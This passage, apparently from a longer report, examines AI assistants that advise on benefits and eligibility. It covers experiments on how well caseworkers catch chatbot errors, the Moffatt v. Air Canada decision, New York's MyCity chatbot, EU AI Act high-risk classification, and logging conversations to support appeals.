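| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where Gosciak and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as about two-thirds. On those questions, a chatbot is worth consulting only if it is right more than four times in five. On hard questions, almost any help is better than none, because unaided caseworkers did no better than guessing. However, the figures for easy questions come from only four questions. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestion they could find for each question, so a chatbot's ordinary mistakes might mislead people less.

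### How much human review catches

Across all 35 questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion still answered correctly 18.5% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw none. When the suggestion was correct, they answered correctly 73% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, they would therefore get

0.85 × 73% + 0.15 × 18.5% ≈ 65%

of these questions right, which is 20 points below the chatbot alone. Review stopped fewer than one in five errors and spoiled more than a quarter of the correct answers.

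The test doesn't show that applicants should ask the chatbot directly, because it supplied the client's details and a list of possible answers. In practice, a caseworker has to ask for details that clients leave out.

The experiment shows that people are poor at judging a chatbot's accuracy from its answers. The correlation between how accurate caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was came to 0.04, practically zero. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word citations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check an answer, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. Any improvement will depend on people having the time and motivation to read the citations. In the experiment, participants typically spent under 40 seconds on a question, and 37% failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

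They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That would prevent the damage on easy questions but remove the large gain on hard ones. A ban makes sense only if caseworkers who are close to guessing have another source, such as a specialist they can call.

### Nava's chatbot in use

The company Nava built a chatbot that retrieves passages from vetted sources and links to them. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a set of 89 questions, removing the answer options lowered its score from 85% to 76%, partly because open questions were more ambiguous. About a quarter of its free-text answers failed, although Chen and colleagues describe the chatbot as preventing hallucinations.

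In a 14-week pilot, Nava gave the chatbot to 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% used it, averaging 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. When asked whether they would recommend it, 40% were enthusiastic and about 29%, judging by the overall score of 11, were critical. The evidence that it made their work easier was inconclusive.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%. This figure seems to come from the experiment with prepared suggestions, where a 40% increase over the unaided score would be about 20 points. It doesn't measure the advice that clients received during the pilot.

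Some users checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed, according to Nava PBC. Others wanted local information it lacked, such as nearby shelters. People who ask one question a week have little chance to learn which kinds of answers are unreliable, so an institution can't count on experience to make them better at reviewing answers.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

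Reviewers did better in a trial at Colorado's labour department, although the software they were reviewing didn't save them time. Magesh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 tests of legal research tools, studied unemployment insurance claims. An adjudicator decides whether a claimant earned enough and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the claimant and the former employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both.

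To help with this, the team trained one model to suggest topics based on the claim and another to draft questions about the topics the adjudicator selects. The claims had to stay inside the department's systems, so the team fine-tuned open models there, using LoRA on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The drafting model was trained on 46,000 examples based on questions that experienced adjudicators had sent in earlier cases.

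Eight adjudicators then wrote 788 drafts for past claims, working with the tool one week and without it the next. Six members of the department's quality assurance team compared pairs of drafts without knowing where each came from.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But the average drafting time fell by only four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the quality team had no clear preference for drafts written with the tool. Those drafts also averaged 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, which means more work for the people who answer them.

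The tool would have looked successful in a weaker study that compared its drafts only with the questions the department had originally sent. The quality team preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of those comparisons and the original questions in 31%. But the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the tool beat the original questions by even more, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were in a trial.

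Two adjudicators reported that the tool often found topics they would have missed, and they did write better questions with it. The tool might therefore help new staff, but two people are too few to rely on.

Fine-tuning suited this task because the model didn't have to recall a current rule. The facts of each claim were in the prompt, and the model learned in training how experienced adjudicators ask about such facts, a skill that changes slowly. If Colorado changed which reasons for leaving a job are acceptable, adjudicators would apply the new rule themselves, though the model might keep suggesting topics that no longer mattered. An adjudicator would usually need only a minute to fix a bad draft, whereas a student can lose a place because of a wrong deadline. The trial is therefore weak evidence against premise 2, which concerns rules that an assistant has to state correctly.

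The adjudicators were also much more active reviewers than the Los Angeles caseworkers. They sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions. The adjudicators worked on one programme and had the claim on the same screen as the draft, while the caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes and had nothing to check the suggestions against. An institution that relies on human review should give reviewers the relevant source and enough time to read it.

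Like any model fine-tuned on personal files, this one could also repeat one claimant's details in a question to another claimant, so adjudicators would need to watch for that.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When nobody reviews the answer, the institution may have to pay for the mistake. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He paid $1,630.36 for two flights, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded applications after travel.

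The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that the airline wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

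A link under a wrong answer may therefore not protect the institution. The chatbot gave Moffatt an answer that its own citation contradicted. It probably wasn't a RAG system, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out, but the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) has limited weight elsewhere. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it low-level and rather superficially analysed. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a public university might argue that its relationship with an applicant is different.

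Moffatt's case was also a wrong "yes", and he had receipts to show what he had lost. A student who never applied for a grant because of a wrong "no" would have to show that they would otherwise have applied and qualified. Many such students wouldn't know they had a claim.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and promoted it as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in the city. If businesses had followed these answers, much of the harm would have fallen on workers, customers and tenants, who never saw the answers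 and so couldn't have challenged them.

The chatbot had access to official pages but still gave wrong answers. The reporters checked its answers but not the passages it retrieved, so it's unclear whether it failed to find the right pages or misinterpreted them.

The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. In March 2024 Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had alluded to the Air Canada case and insisted that the same couldn't happen to government.

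The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The stated reason was to save money. A city law also requires a new office to assess the risks of such tools and handle complaints from the public. That office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign of it in July.

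### When EU law treats an assistant as high-risk

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and sets requirements before anyone suffers harm. It lists uses of AI that it considers high-risk, including some in education and public benefits, and providers of such systems must meet standards for accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include several examples that resemble the assistants discussed here:

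| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| University chatbot giving general information about admission | Not high-risk |
| System assessing eligibility for a scholarship from income, expenses and family size | High-risk |
| Chatbot giving a benefits official facts from an applicant's file, such as age | Exempt, if the official reviews the information |
| Chatbot answering an official's legal questions about one applicant's case | High-risk |

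An assistant that only gives people general information is therefore outside the high-risk category. Marburg's assistant for applicants closely matches the first example. An assistant that takes a student's income and answers "you don't qualify" is harder to classify. It makes no official decision, but the draft also classifies a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, even if the system plays no part in granting them. A university or agency planning such an assistant should get legal advice before assuming that it only informs.

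The draft exempts the admissions chatbot because its answers can't influence the university's decision. This reasoning also leaves a gap, because a wrong "no" can stop a student from applying, and then the university has no decision to make. A system with the fewest legal duties can therefore cause the harm that is hardest to detect.

If several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as one system, even if a search component would be exempt by itself, so modular design doesn't help a builder avoid the rules. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the system's category either, which seems sensible after the Los Angeles experiment. Institutions can also acquire duties by accident. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that an organisation that uses a general tool such as ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose may take on the tool provider's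 obligations.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses in education and essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that a separate duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

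### What a record adds to an appeal

Anyone who challenges an assistant's answer first has to prove what it was. Moffatt had a screenshot, but most people won't think to take one. Any assistant, including a closed-book model, can log questions and answers, and institutions should let people download their own conversations.

A log of the retrieved passages helps builders trace faults and also helps settle who was responsible. Suppose a student misses the English deadline because of a wrong answer. If the log shows that the generator received an expired clause, the office had failed to update its collection. If the passage was about another programme, staff can check whether the student named the wrong programme or the assistant never asked which one they meant.

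These details give both sides evidence to examine, though they may not settle the appeal. A university would still have to decide whether bad advice justifies an extension, and the passages in a prompt don't prove what caused the answer. Air Canada lost partly because it supplied so little evidence. It didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, and when it offered no figure for the bereavement fare, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

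The record can also help people who haven't appealed. Once staff know that a clause was out of date, they can search it for every answer based on that version of the clause and contact the students who received them. This is one of the few ways to reach someone who was wrongly told no and gave up. With a closed-book model, staff could search for similar questions, but they would have to reread each answer to find the errors.

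The university has to know who asked in order to contact students, which conflicts with the advice to log as little personal data as possible. It could let students leave an email address for corrections, and delete the address after the deadline for applying or appealing has passed.
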